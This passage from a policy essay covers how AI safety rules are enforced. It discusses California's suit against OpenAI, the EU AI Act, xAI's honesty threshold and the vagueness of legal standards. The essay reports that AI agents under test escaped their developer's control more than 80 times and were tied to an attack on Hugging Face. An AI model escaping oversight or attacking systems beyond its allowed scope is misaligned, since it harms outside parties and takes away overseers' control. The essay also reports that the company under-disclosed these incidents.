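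Each member state's authorities will enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules, which start to apply from December 2027. This adds a source of disagreement that SB 53 doesn't have. A provider might satisfy the Spanish regulator and fail in another country with the same software and evidence.

### What California's suit against OpenAI is about

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case is the most prominent attempt so far to enforce safety duties against an AI developer, but it doesn't depend mainly on the wording of a safety requirement. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

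The introduction to California's complaint concentrates on what OpenAI did and knew, alleging that the company tested dangerous models in an exploitable environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI told Boone (2026) that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. A court could resolve much of this from logs and internal messages.

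Wording could still matter. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and if the state relies on the Preparedness Framework to prove that, the company may defend itself with its own reading, as it did in February. "Unfair" is also a broad word. In a similar dispute, *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel group argued that it had no fair notice that weak cybersecurity could count as an "unfair" practice under federal law. A federal appeals court rejected the argument, though it was interpreting a different statute.

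The size of the penalty may also depend on interpretation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead. The programmers who automated a speed limit had the same difficulty deciding what counted as one offence.

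### Limits that come from staff, access or will

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Part of the gap could come from different definitions of losing control, but outsiders can't check this without details of each incident, and a clearer definition of "incident" would not help investigators who can't see the records. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

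A regulator could find out how much a requirement's wording matters by recording why each complaint ended without action. Suppose it received 40 complaints and penalised nobody. Staff had no time to open 22 of them, and 10 stalled because the company withheld evidence. In five, staff had all the evidence but disagreed about what the requirement meant. In the last three, staff agreed there had been a breach, but their managers chose not to act. Rewriting the requirement would directly help with five of the 40.

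Those categories overlap somewhat, because vague wording takes staff longer to apply, gives companies an argument for withholding records, and makes managers more worried about losing in court. But New York City's review of hiring audits went badly because nobody used the agency's detailed workbook.

Enforcement also depends on companies' willingness to apply their own rules. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Some companies have acted on their thresholds even when that meant interrupting their work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when OpenAI concluded in August that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused some internal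 work until it had stronger security controls.

### The case for leaving standards vague

When a limit is precise, a company knows exactly how little it has to do. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. As Gallagher tells it, the company then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The number was clear, but xAI still disputed which models it covered. It later released a model that scored 49%, just under the limit. A duty to keep dishonesty "appropriately low" would have given critics more room to object to the 49%.

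Uncertainty can also make companies more careful. Suppose the tuberculosis software detects 80% of cases, each additional percentage point costs $1 million, and the penalty for failing is $20 million. If the required rate is exactly 90%, the company spends $10 million to reach it and stops.

Now suppose assessors set the threshold anywhere between 88% and 92%, with equal probability. Each point above 88% reduces the chance of a penalty by 25 percentage points, which is worth $5 million, so the company raises the software to 92%. If assessors instead set the threshold anywhere between 70% and 100%, each point reduces the chance of a penalty by only about 3.3 percentage points. That is worth about $0.67 million, less than the point costs, so the company leaves the software at 80%.

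Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about what the law requires can lead companies to do either too much or too little to comply. Slight disagreement among assessors may therefore improve safety, but wide disagreement can leave companies with no reason to try to comply. Drafters who want a vague standard to deter evasion need to know how widely assessors disagree, which they can measure with vignettes that vary the detection rate.

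Vague standards also let regulators respond to new technology without waiting for a legislature. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 may be stronger for not prescribing technical standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which are best. This is a persuasive reason to leave technical standards out of the law, since a benchmark can become useless within months, but it is a weaker reason to let companies choose the words by which the state will judge them.

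Disagreement among engineers need not last, either. A single court ruling can settle a reading for everyone, however evenly engineers had split beforehand.

Engineers have to interpret a requirement before a regulator or court rules on what it means. OpenAI had to choose its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex before releasing the model, and ten months later nobody with authority appears to have said whether it chose correctly. In the EU, a national court that asks the Court of Justice to interpret a law typically waits more than a year for the answer, and it can ask only once somebody has brought a case. By then a company may have replaced the disputed model several times. A regulator can shorten the wait by publishing its verdicts on realistic cases before the requirement takes effect. It can correct those verdicts if a court later disagrees.
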